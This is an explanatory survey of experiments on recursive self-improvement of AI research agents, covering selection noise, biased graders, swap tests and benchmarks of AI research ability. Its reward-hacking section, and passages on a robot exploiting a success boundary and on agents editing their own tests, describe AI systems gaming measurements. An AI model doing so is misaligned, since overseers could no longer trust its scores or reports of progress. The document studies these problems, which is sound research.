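Improving an agent that is already good is a harder test for a loop. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, attempted this at the company Weco AI with a system called AIDE². The system tries to improve a research agent, which edits an existing program to try to raise its score. For example, the agent might edit a training script to make the resulting model more accurate.

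AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task. It writes a candidate solution, runs it, sees a public score, and edits that candidate or another one. It continues until it has spent a fixed sum of money on using the language model and running its programs, then submits one solution.

In the outer loop, a second agent treats the first agent's code as the program to improve. It reads the earlier versions and their grades, and proposes a rewrite of the best version so far. The system runs the rewritten agent on the whole set of tasks and computes its grade:

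*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) × [*r*₁(*x*₁) + *r*₂(*x*₂) + … + *r*_T(*x*_T)]

Here *T* is the number of tasks, *x*₁ is agent *a*'s solution to the first task, and *r*₁ is that solution's score on private data. In practice, the system runs each task several times and averages the results. If the new grade is higher than the best so far, the next round edits the rewritten agent. Suppose the best agent so far has private scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks, for a grade of 0.70. A rewrite that scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.85 gets 0.75 and replaces it, despite doing worse on the first task.

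Because the budget is fixed, an agent can raise its grade only by using the same money better, which is what Srikanth and colleagues mean by research efficiency. The inner agent sees only public scores while it works, so it cannot tune its solutions to the data behind the private scores, which decide its grade. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the public score, so a loop that relied on public scores could have accepted them.

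The outer agent does see the grades, however, and the loop uses them for selection in every round. The grades can therefore show that an agent's solutions hold up on new data, but showing that the agent is better at research in general requires tasks from outside the loop.

The tasks covered machine-learning engineering, contest-style optimisation problems, and improving other agents' harnesses. Every inner agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The starting agent was a simplified version of AIDE, an earlier research agent. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, and it kept that role throughout the main run.

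Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted agent becomes the text that the next round edits. But the agent doing the editing stayed the same in the main run, so that run tests whether a fixed, human-built improver can keep finding better research agents.

### The eight-day run

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites of the agent. The loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further complete runs accepted two and four changes, so the method has worked more than once, but getting as many as seven may have been luck.

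Accepted changes raised the grade by about 0.011 on average. Srikanth and colleagues say that differences of 0.004 to 0.007 are small compared with the variation between runs, and picking the highest of many noisy grades favours agents that got lucky. For this reason, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence behind self-improvement claims, records whether each loop allowed for noise before accepting a change.

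The stronger evidence comes from four external benchmarks that did not influence the run. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains tasks in realistic research code. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent must improve the physics core of a weather-forecasting program, a task unlike any used for selection. Higher scores are better on all four, and the ± figures are standard errors.

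| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beats the starting agent on every benchmark, and selection noise cannot explain that. Its lead over the human-built agent is less consistent. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better there than the simplified starting agent. The two are level on FML-Bench, and the difference on MLE-Bench is about the size of the error. On the weather task, both evolved agents found nearly the same solution on every attempt, while the others found a comparable one at most once in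 three attempts. That result is striking, but it comes from a single task.

Progress also slowed. Most of the improvement had arrived by agent 47, and after that only ALE-Bench shows a clear gain.

### Less reward hacking

A loop that selects agents by their score might well produce agents that are good at inflating it. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this on a type of task the loop had not used, writing fast code for graphics chips. The agent tries to speed up one small routine and sees only how fast that routine runs by itself. The researchers then put the routine into a real training program. They counted it as reward hacking if the routine had appeared more than 2% faster by itself but, in the training program, lost over half of that speed-up or crashed.

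By this measure, the starting agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases, agent 47 in 39%, agent 85 in 32% and the human-built agent in 39%. Agent 85, the final agent, therefore hacked in about nine fewer cases than the starting agent and about three fewer than the human-built one. The measure is based only on outcomes, so it also counts honest optimisations that did not carry over. Even so, the rate fell although the loop never rewarded honesty. The hidden scores are a likely reason, since an agent whose solutions work only on public data gets a poor grade, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

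### What the winning agent does differently

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. An agent that does this can easily get stuck, because nearly every later solution descends from one early draft. Agent 85 instead labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and chooses between strategies. It usually chooses with a standard rule that adds a bonus to strategies it has tried less often, so it returns to promising ones it has neglected. Every fifth step, it continues the best solution so far under a different strategy, to keep the progress already made while breaking out of a stalled line of work.

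The other main change shortens the prompts. The starting agent pasted the full history of its work into every drafting and improvement prompt, so prompts grew until some runs exceeded the model's context limit and ended early. Agent 85 instead includes a short summary of the original program and recent attempts. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 7 times smaller on MLE-Bench and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Under a fixed budget, smaller prompts can leave room for more attempts.

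Agent 85 also includes up to three recurring error messages from past attempts in its prompts, but only if at least 15% of those attempts crashed.

Not everything it added was useful. One rule was meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it on the external benchmarks, they found it had never changed a choice. Another change, included in agent 85, fixed one task's scoring script, which failed on every case whenever any one case failed. The fix was legitimate, but it could have raised the grade without making the agent a better researcher. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which changes drive the performance.

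Many of the rejected proposals were textbook methods. Having a language model compare solutions in pairs lowered the grade by 0.090, and keeping separate populations of solutions lowered it by 0.021. The loop tried several forms of majority voting and kept none, apparently because the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more search. None of the winning ideas is new to computer science, but much of what engineers do when they build such agents is find which ideas work together under a given budget.

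### The ignition test

All of this concerns the agents that the loop produces. To test whether they had also become better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues put agent 47 in charge of the outer loop. They call this an ignition test, because a loop of this kind can build on its own gains only if the agents it produces run it better than the agent they replace.

Srikanth and colleagues ran two sets of three runs, each 50 steps long. All six runs began with agent 47 as the agent to be improved. Agent 47 also did the rewriting in one set, and the human-built agent did it in the other. The average final grades were 0.780 when agent 47 did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-built agent did. Agent 47's runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps, against about 40 for the others, which would be a big reduction if it were real. They call the result inconclusive because each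 set had only three runs and the runs varied widely.

So the test demonstrates neither a gain nor a loss as an improver, and an agent that a loop produced in a few days performed about as well as one that people spent two years building. The final grades may also hide a difference between the two. Both averages are very close to the 0.778 that the main run reached, which could mean that these tasks leave little room for any improver to score higher. Repeating the test with more runs, and with external benchmarks at the end, would resolve much of this uncertainty, but Srikanth and colleagues say the cost is prohibitive.

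The result is consistent with *Hyperagents*, in which the later improver easily beat a minimal one. The comparison here was with a strong improver, and no difference showed. Improving a weak improver seems fairly easy, but none of these experiments has shown a loop improving a good one.

### The model stays the same

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a pair (*θ*, *Σ*), where *θ* is the model's weights and *Σ* is the harness. In STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AIDE², only *Σ* changes. These changes may help the agent search better, remember more and waste less, but they don't improve the model that reads the prompts and writes the code.

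That still leaves a lot of room. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let a loop rewrite only an agent's memory: its stored skills, its record of progress, the rules for when to recall a skill and the checks on whether a step is done. This raised Claude Opus 5's score on simulated retail customer-service tasks from 72.4% to 87.9%. Yu and colleagues call the loop recursive because each new version of the memory changes the behaviour that the next update learns from. But the agent that proposed the changes and the test for accepting them stayed fixed.

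A better harness can also help models other than the one it was developed on. When Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent with the same model. In AIDE², Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench with the final harness and a larger budget, above the 1796 that Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5 scored with the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, though, Fable 5 gained almost nothing from the new harness, perhaps because a stronger model can already do some of what the harness provides.

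Fixed tests also limit self-improvement. The University of Cambridge reported in *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that an agent's progress slows or stalls once its versions all score about the same on the tests. Hyperagents can rewrite almost everything about themselves, but in the main experiments they could not change the tests or the rule for choosing which versions become parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed partly for safety, since an agent that can edit its own tests can raise its score without getting better at its work.

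The obvious next step is to let an agent edit the code that trains its model. "Darwin Gödel Machine" considers this step but leaves it out because training a model takes so much computing power. Testing an edit to a training method may require a whole training run, whereas an edit to a harness needs only one round of tests.

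## How can one tell a loop that compounds from one that only seems to?

AIDE²'s main run raised the grade of its research agent. The rise might mean that the final agent is better, that the loop reliably produces good agents, or that those agents have become better at improving agents. No single experiment could establish all three. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng separate five claims that researchers often conflate in papers on self-improvement, and count how often those papers include the evidence for each.

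### Five claims and their evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better than the starting one | A gain on tasks that played no part in any choice, with equal budgets and a grader that does not share the loop's biases | A gain on the loop's own tests, or a count of accepted changes |
| Gains accumulate over rounds | Scores for successive versions on one fixed outside test | The loop's own scores, or an outside test of the last version only |
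| The loop works repeatedly | Two or more complete runs from the same start, with an outside test of each result | Several tests of one finished system |
| The improver gets better | A swap test | A better final system, or permission to edit the improver |
| Improver gains grow | Repeated swap tests in which the gains get larger, with the total cost | Accelerating scores, or a few good rounds |

A loop could produce a better system on every run even if all the gain came in one early round and the improver never changed. A loop with a fixed improver can also deliver steady, repeatable gains. Many useful systems work this way, though they are not recursive.

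Even a real gain may come mostly from the money spent rather than from the loop. Suppose the money spent on rewriting an agent could have paid for the original agent to attempt every task fifty times. If keeping the best of those attempts raises the score just as much, rewriting the agent had no advantage over running it repeatedly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore recommend comparing the loop with another use of the same budget.

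### How noise passes for progress

Suppose an agent scores 70 on a test where scores vary by a few points between attempts. It proposes five rewrites of itself, none of which changes its ability, and they score 68, 71, 69, 74 and 70. A loop that accepts every new high would accept the 71 and then the 74, and record two improvements and a gain of four points.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how often this should happen in what they call a null loop, where no proposal is any better than the starting system. They assume that each score contains an independent random error from the same distribution. The loop accepts a proposal only if it has the highest score so far. Since only luck separates the systems, each is equally likely to hold the record. The first proposal therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of acceptance, the second has a 1 in 3 chance, and the 99th has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number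 of accepted changes is the sum of these chances:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The recorded score never falls, because the loop never accepts a lower one. If the marking errors follow a bell curve, the expected rise after 99 proposals is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of those errors. On a fresh test with unbiased marking, the expected gain is zero.

AIDE² accepted seven of 99 changes in its main run, and four and two in two further runs. The average of 4.3 is about what a null loop would accept, and about one null loop in nine would accept seven or more, so the number of accepted changes is no evidence that the agents got better. The timing of the acceptances fits a null loop less well. In a null loop, records get rarer as there are more scores to beat, so only about 1.3 acceptances should come after the 25th proposal, but the main run had five. This suggests that the agents may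 have improved, though it is easy to find a pattern in a single run by looking for one.

The comparison is rough because AIDE²'s proposals share code and run on the same tasks, so their errors are not independent. If the errors were perfectly correlated, a null loop would accept nothing, so 4.2 is a reference point and not a minimum. Some proposals also crashed and received no grade, which left fewer chances for a lucky record. The final agent's gains on the four external benchmarks are much better evidence, because luck on the selection tasks would not carry over to them.

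Lucky scores occur in practice. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite Athanor, a system that automates the later stages of model training. Its developers retested 23 of its best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Wrongly accepting a candidate can do lasting damage, because every later round builds on that candidate. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison can derail the rest of a search.

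Developers can run the same loop with shuffled feedback to measure how much apparent improvement comes from selection alone. They can also require stronger evidence before accepting a change. In one set of experiments, a rule that accounts for repeated use of the same test cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero.

### Running the loop again

Chance also affects what a loop learns. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied two methods in which a web-browsing agent writes notes after each task and consults them on later ones. They ran each method three times on three benchmarks. In 17 of 24 cases, results varied more between runs than they did for an agent that kept no notes. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without notes and 7.8 with the ReasoningBank method.

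The notes show how early accidents can compound. A map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated travel distances with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. This occasionally gave the right answer, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent used the formula afterwards. Other notes contained advice to use programming interfaces, which the agent couldn't do because it could only operate a browser.

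The order of the tasks mattered even more. In the benchmark's usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent did about 4.5 points worse than with no notes. Giving it clearer feedback and instructions when it wrote its notes recovered 31% of the loss.

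The agent in these tests already did about as well without notes as earlier agents had with them, so it may have had less to gain. Still, a method that helps in one order and hurts in another hasn't been shown to work repeatedly.

### A grader that shares the loop's bias

New tasks protect against lucky selection but not against a biased grader. Suppose a judge overrates long answers. A loop that relies on this judge will tend to produce longer answers, and a similar judge will overrate them on new tasks too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the resulting error as

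measured gain − true gain = *λ* × (*b*_final − *b*_start)

on average, where *b* is the number of points by which the loop's judge overrates a system, and *λ* is how strongly the final grader shares that bias. If the overrating grows from 1 point to 9 and *λ* is 0.5, the final test reports a gain that is 4 points too large. If *λ* is 0, the bias has no effect on the result.

Choosing a judge from another developer does not guarantee a low *λ*. Judges from several developers accepted many of the wrong answers that Zhou's self-play model had learned to give. The only way to estimate *λ* is to compare the grader with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answers or a panel of experts whose agreement is known.

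In two systems from the literature that Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed, the apparent gains depended on how the work was graded. In MASS, one model acts as agent, evaluator and improver. Model judges found that its work improved, but on two benchmarks that run the code, scores fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, where evaluators evolve together with the agents, a panel of graders rated an evolved proof-writer above a human-built one. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

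When a loop also rewrites its own judge, a score from round ten may not mean the same as one from round one. Comparing the scores with a fixed outside reference can show whether the judge's standard has changed.

### Separating the improver from the system

Even perfectly accurate scores cannot show that an improver has got better if the system it works on changes too. A later round may bring a bigger gain because the improver is more skilled, or because the system has become easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 on average from A and 0.8 from B.

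| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 (observed) | 0.1 (not observed) |
| System B | 0.8 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

If the run pairs the earlier improver with A and the later one with B, the gain appears to grow by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good. Choosing agents with equal starting scores doesn't solve this. Two agents may both score zero, one because it lacks some skill and the other because it writes its answers in the wrong format, which one small edit can fix. It is also possible to miss real progress in the improver, since gains can shrink near the top of a scale even while the improver gets better.

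Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that more runs of this kind cannot settle the question if the state of the system always determines which improver works on it. Each run fills in only the diagonal of the table, so a theory in which the improver matters and one in which it makes no difference can predict exactly the same observations.

A swap test compares the original and updated improvers by running each on a copy of the same system. In a test of MetaRSI, a system that updates its own improver, the original improver raised one copy's score by 4.9 points and the updated improver raised the other's by 7.2, with the same budget and on protected test data. This is direct evidence that the updated improver is better, at least from that starting point. The result can depend on conditions such as the language model used. STOP's later improver did better than its earlier one with GPT-4 but worse with GPT-3.5.

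A more common experiment is to run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SelfImprove-Bench* with a coding agent that plays a combat game. The agent's score rose from 0.751 to 1.207 with the fixed improver and to 1.326 with the changeable one. This suggests that letting the improver change was worthwhile, although the fixed improver achieved about four-fifths of the gain. The comparison does not isolate the improver's skill, because the two runs were improving different agents after the first few rounds.

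Being allowed to edit its improver is even weaker evidence that a system's loop compounds. In the benchmark's main runs, Hyperagents could rewrite its improver, but none of the changes it kept across six games altered it. In a separate experiment on a different harness, where the setup explicitly allowed the improver to evolve, changes to the improver made up roughly 20% to 45% of those kept.

Showing that improver gains grow would take a series of swap tests, and the evidence for such growth is weaker. In *Hyperagents*, runs that began with agents from earlier tasks finished only slightly ahead of runs that began from scratch, and the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a small lead matters by that stage, because high scores are harder to raise. That is reasonable, but the same argument could be made about almost any plateau. Giving successive improvers the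 same low-scoring system would avoid this problem.

### How often researchers report the evidence

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. The search returned 173 papers, of which 114 ran an improvement loop, evaluated it and claimed a gain. Of those 114, 90 called their own loop recursive self-improvement. The literature is very new, and 55 of the 173 papers had appeared in the first 17 days of October.

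Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not influenced any choice. Only 22% tested the results of two or more complete runs, and 73% either reported a single run or did not say how many. The cost of a full run probably explains much of this. About 37% compared the loop with another use of the same budget, and 19% included a control such as shuffled feedback. The loop changed its own evaluator in 14 studies, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference.

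Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver. Twenty-three of them reported some relevant comparison, and 22 of the comparisons favoured the new method. But only four ran a proper swap test, with identical starting systems and equal budgets. Three more used the same starting system but did not state that the budgets were equal, and seven compared a changing improver with a fixed one. AIDE² is not among the 26 because Srikanth and colleagues, who ran a swap test, did not claim a gain from it.

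These percentages are approximate because an AI assistant classified the papers first and no person checked most of its entries. A human coder independently classified a random sample of 30 papers, and another reader settled the 177 disagreements, agreeing with the human in 174. Of the 22 studies in that sample that called their own loop recursive, only 45% had tested on tasks the loop had not used, and 14% had tested repeated runs. The full census therefore probably overstates the field's rigor. The figure of four in 26 is more reliable because an independent coder checked every improver comparison.

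That figure depends on a strict rule, however. In a separate set of 20 well-known works, Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count Zhang and colleagues' *Hyperagents* as having run a swap test, because its transfer experiment moved the task agent and meta agent together. But the paper also reports moving the meta agent alone, which seems to meet the rule.

Missing evidence doesn't show that a loop failed, but 24 of the 114 studies reported gains that shrank, reversed or disappeared when the researchers checked them. In one robotics study, the loop ran for 123 rounds and accepted changes that had passed several tests, yet the robot never completed the target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that counted as reaching an object. In a study of heart recordings, three rounds cut the error rate on the loop's own feedback set from 40% to 21%, but the gains on seven outside benchmarks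 fell from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third.

### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Several benchmarks from late 2026 test self-improved agents on tasks that were not part of the loop. *SelfImprove-Bench* generates game tasks at a chosen difficulty, so it can vary how much the test tasks differ from the practice tasks. Its main experiment tested three self-improvement methods on six games. One rewrites a playbook of advice, another rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and harness, and the third is Hyperagents.

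| Test tasks | Pairings that improved |
|---|---|
| Practice tasks, replayed later | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| Another game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |

Most of the agents had learned something general about their game, but half of them gained nothing when they moved to a related one. In 8 of the 18 pairings, agents also did worse when they replayed old tasks, which suggests that later edits can undo earlier gains. Some agents did transfer well, though. A Hyperagents agent that had practised only on the combat game did slightly better at a farming game than one that had practised on farming.

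Ranking methods by their final scores can mislead, because they may start from different scores. On new farming tasks, Hyperagents finished ahead of the method that rewrites the harness, 1.179 to 1.080. On harder ones it finished behind, 0.942 to 1.069, but it had improved from 0.857, while the harness method had fallen slightly from 1.073.

In scientific work, the gains look less dependable. *RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) had each of four self-improving systems practise on six sets of tasks, which produced 24 updated agents. It then froze each agent and compared it with its starting version on 20 new modelling tasks from physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and earth and space science. Half of the updated agents did worse overall. An update with no effect would also do worse about half the time, so this result is what one might see if practice made no difference on average.

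Averages can hide losses, too. If an agent gains 30% on eight tasks and loses 5% on the other twelve, its average gain is 9%, even though it got worse at most of them. *RecurSciBench* reports real cases in which the overall score rose while the agent did worse on most tasks.

The clearest gains come from board games. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had models play chess, Go and Hex, study the results, and revise a collection of tools and notes for 20 rounds. Every game began with a fresh context, so the model could carry forward only what it had saved. In the harder version of chess, Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% in new games at the start and averaged 73.3% over the last five checkpoints. Claude Opus 5 went from 25.0% to 66.4%. The starting scores come from only 12 games each, but the gains are large, and the models received no feedback from the games used to measure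 them.

Other models barely improved, and a few got worse. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. In Go, Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80% against opponents at the level it had practiced against, and from 0% to 50% against stronger ones. Part of the difference between models was whether they used what they had saved. The models that learned least often ignored relevant tools or notes they had saved. The better learners used theirs, though they sometimes still lost.

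Singh and colleagues also divided each model's gain in new games by the cost of its practice and revision. Until progress levelled off, GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 298 percentage points per $1,000 and Fable 5 about 57, although Fable 5 ended with the higher score. Skill at learning did not reliably carry over between games. In NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 2,000 to 6,000.

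## How much of AI research can AI systems already do?

The loops in published experiments mostly improve something small, such as an agent's harness or its notes on a board game. AI companies hope to automate a much larger job, the research that produces each new model.

Suppose a team suspects that repeated web pages in its training data are making its models worse. The team first has to decide whether the question is worth the time and computing power. It then designs an experiment, perhaps training one small model on all the data and another without the repeats. Next it writes the code, runs the training, fixes whatever breaks and works out what the results mean. The results usually suggest another experiment. There is plenty of evidence on how well AI writes code and runs experiments, less on how well it chooses experiments, and almost none on how well it chooses problems.

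### Writing code

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, the share had passed 80%. Anthropic counts only lines merged into production code, and thinks the figure is slightly low because its method misses some of Claude's work. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

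The share of lines that AI writes can overstate its share of the work, though. Suppose an engineer writes 100 important lines a day by hand, and now also has an agent produce 900 lines of minor scripts that nobody would have written before. AI now writes 90% of the lines, but the important output hasn't changed. For this reason, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that AI makes engineers less than twice as productive when it writes 90% of their code.

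Success rates are more informative. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

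A Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, so the 76% could be too high if that model misses the same errors as the agent. Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year earlier, which also suggests that Claude has improved. Anthropic's engineers don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

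OpenAI reports that over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This percentage can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's judge treats a session that needed correcting as a failure, while OpenAI includes such sessions among its successes. People at both companies still have a good deal of checking to do, and Anthropic says human review of code has become a bottleneck.

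### Running experiments towards a fixed goal

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

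The figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code. But the test suits AI unusually well, since a timer scores each attempt immediately and the agent can make many attempts.

OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, points to a chart in OpenAI's post that shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These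 figures measure how much the agents run, which may be a poor guide to how much they achieve. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too.

Agents do less well when the goal is fixed but the route to it is indirect. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve small language models by choosing their training data. Each agent had five rounds to search a public library of datasets, pick examples, train the model on them and see how it scored in mathematics, programming, finance, medicine and science. The goal was to raise all five scores. The researchers then measured the results on held-out tests.

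The researchers tried three agents on three models with 3 to 7 billion weights. From each run, they took the version that had scored best on the tests the agent could see. On the held-out tests, the models trained by Claude Code with Opus 5 gained an average of 2.3 percentage points. Those trained by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and those trained by CheetahClaw, an open-source harness running a DeepSeek model, lost 0.3. Scores in medicine and programming improved most, while scores in mathematics usually fell. In the biggest success, a model's medical score rose from 23.7% to 38.5%, but some of that gain came from learning to end its answer with the letter of an option, which the original model had often failed to do.

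In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the best round came before the last. The agents also brought in fewer new datasets as a run went on. Each agent's choices overlapped about as much between different models as between runs on the same model, whereas a person doing this job would be expected to adapt the data to each model's weaknesses. Still, the experiment had no human curators for comparison and its training runs were tiny, so it can't show how far the agents fall short of a specialist. It is a stricter test than the earlier PostTrainBench, in which an agent trains a model for a particular benchmark and the model is then scored on that same benchmark.

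### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can tell what to try next. The company looked through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open question with Claude, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed various models only the work up to that point. Each model proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

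The 64% win rate comes from moments when the researcher's choice was already known to be bad, and such choices are easier to beat. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and there the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time, so the judge evidently didn't favor Claude's ideas regardless of merit. With win rates of 64% and 20%, the model's proposals would win more than half the time overall only if researchers were choosing badly at more than about two-thirds of such moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments.

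### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a more direct test. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the last two. Its eight research tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that models can't be trained on them.

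Two agents split the work so that taste can be measured separately from coding skill. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes experiments in words and reads the reports. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. For comparison, 24 human experts, at least two per task, worked through the same Coder with the same budgets. They had no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

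The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much compute an expert and the model use to reach the same score. If the expert reaches a final score after 40 chip-hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the model's final score is used instead. For example, if the model reaches its final score after 40 chip-hours and the expert reached that score after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

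Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it designed experiments more efficiently than the best of the experts. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier for the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. They trust this trend more than any one model's score, because there are only eight tasks and results differ enormously between them.

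But the quality of the models' final results has improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts' final scores. This measure ignores how much computing a model used. The two trends may both hold because scores tend to flatten late in a run, so a model that finishes only slightly higher may pass the expert's final score many hours earlier.

In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, a weakness that matters for any self-improvement loop. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The model also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

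Most real research has no clear score like TasteVal's, so Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher wasn't told how its work would be marked and couldn't see its scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. In almost every run the models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly.

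### Did anyone invent anything?

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the work was. They had a Claude model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes, and then do the same for the experts' submissions.

| Class | What the submission does | Share of the experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings | 20% |
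| Composed | Combines published parts in a new way | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published part | 8% |
| Invented | Includes a part that is not in the literature | 0% |

None of the models' 540 submissions counted as invented either, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, which included failed and rejected ideas. Weaker runs mostly tuned existing recipes, while runs at half the experts' efficiency or better mostly combined published parts. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026.

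The experts didn't produce new ideas on this task either, so the result doesn't show that AI can't have them. A task with a budget of 40 chip-hours and a fixed measure of success rewards using known methods well, which both the experts and the AI did. Testing whether models can invent would require tasks on which at least some people come up with new ideas.

### Who decides what to work on?

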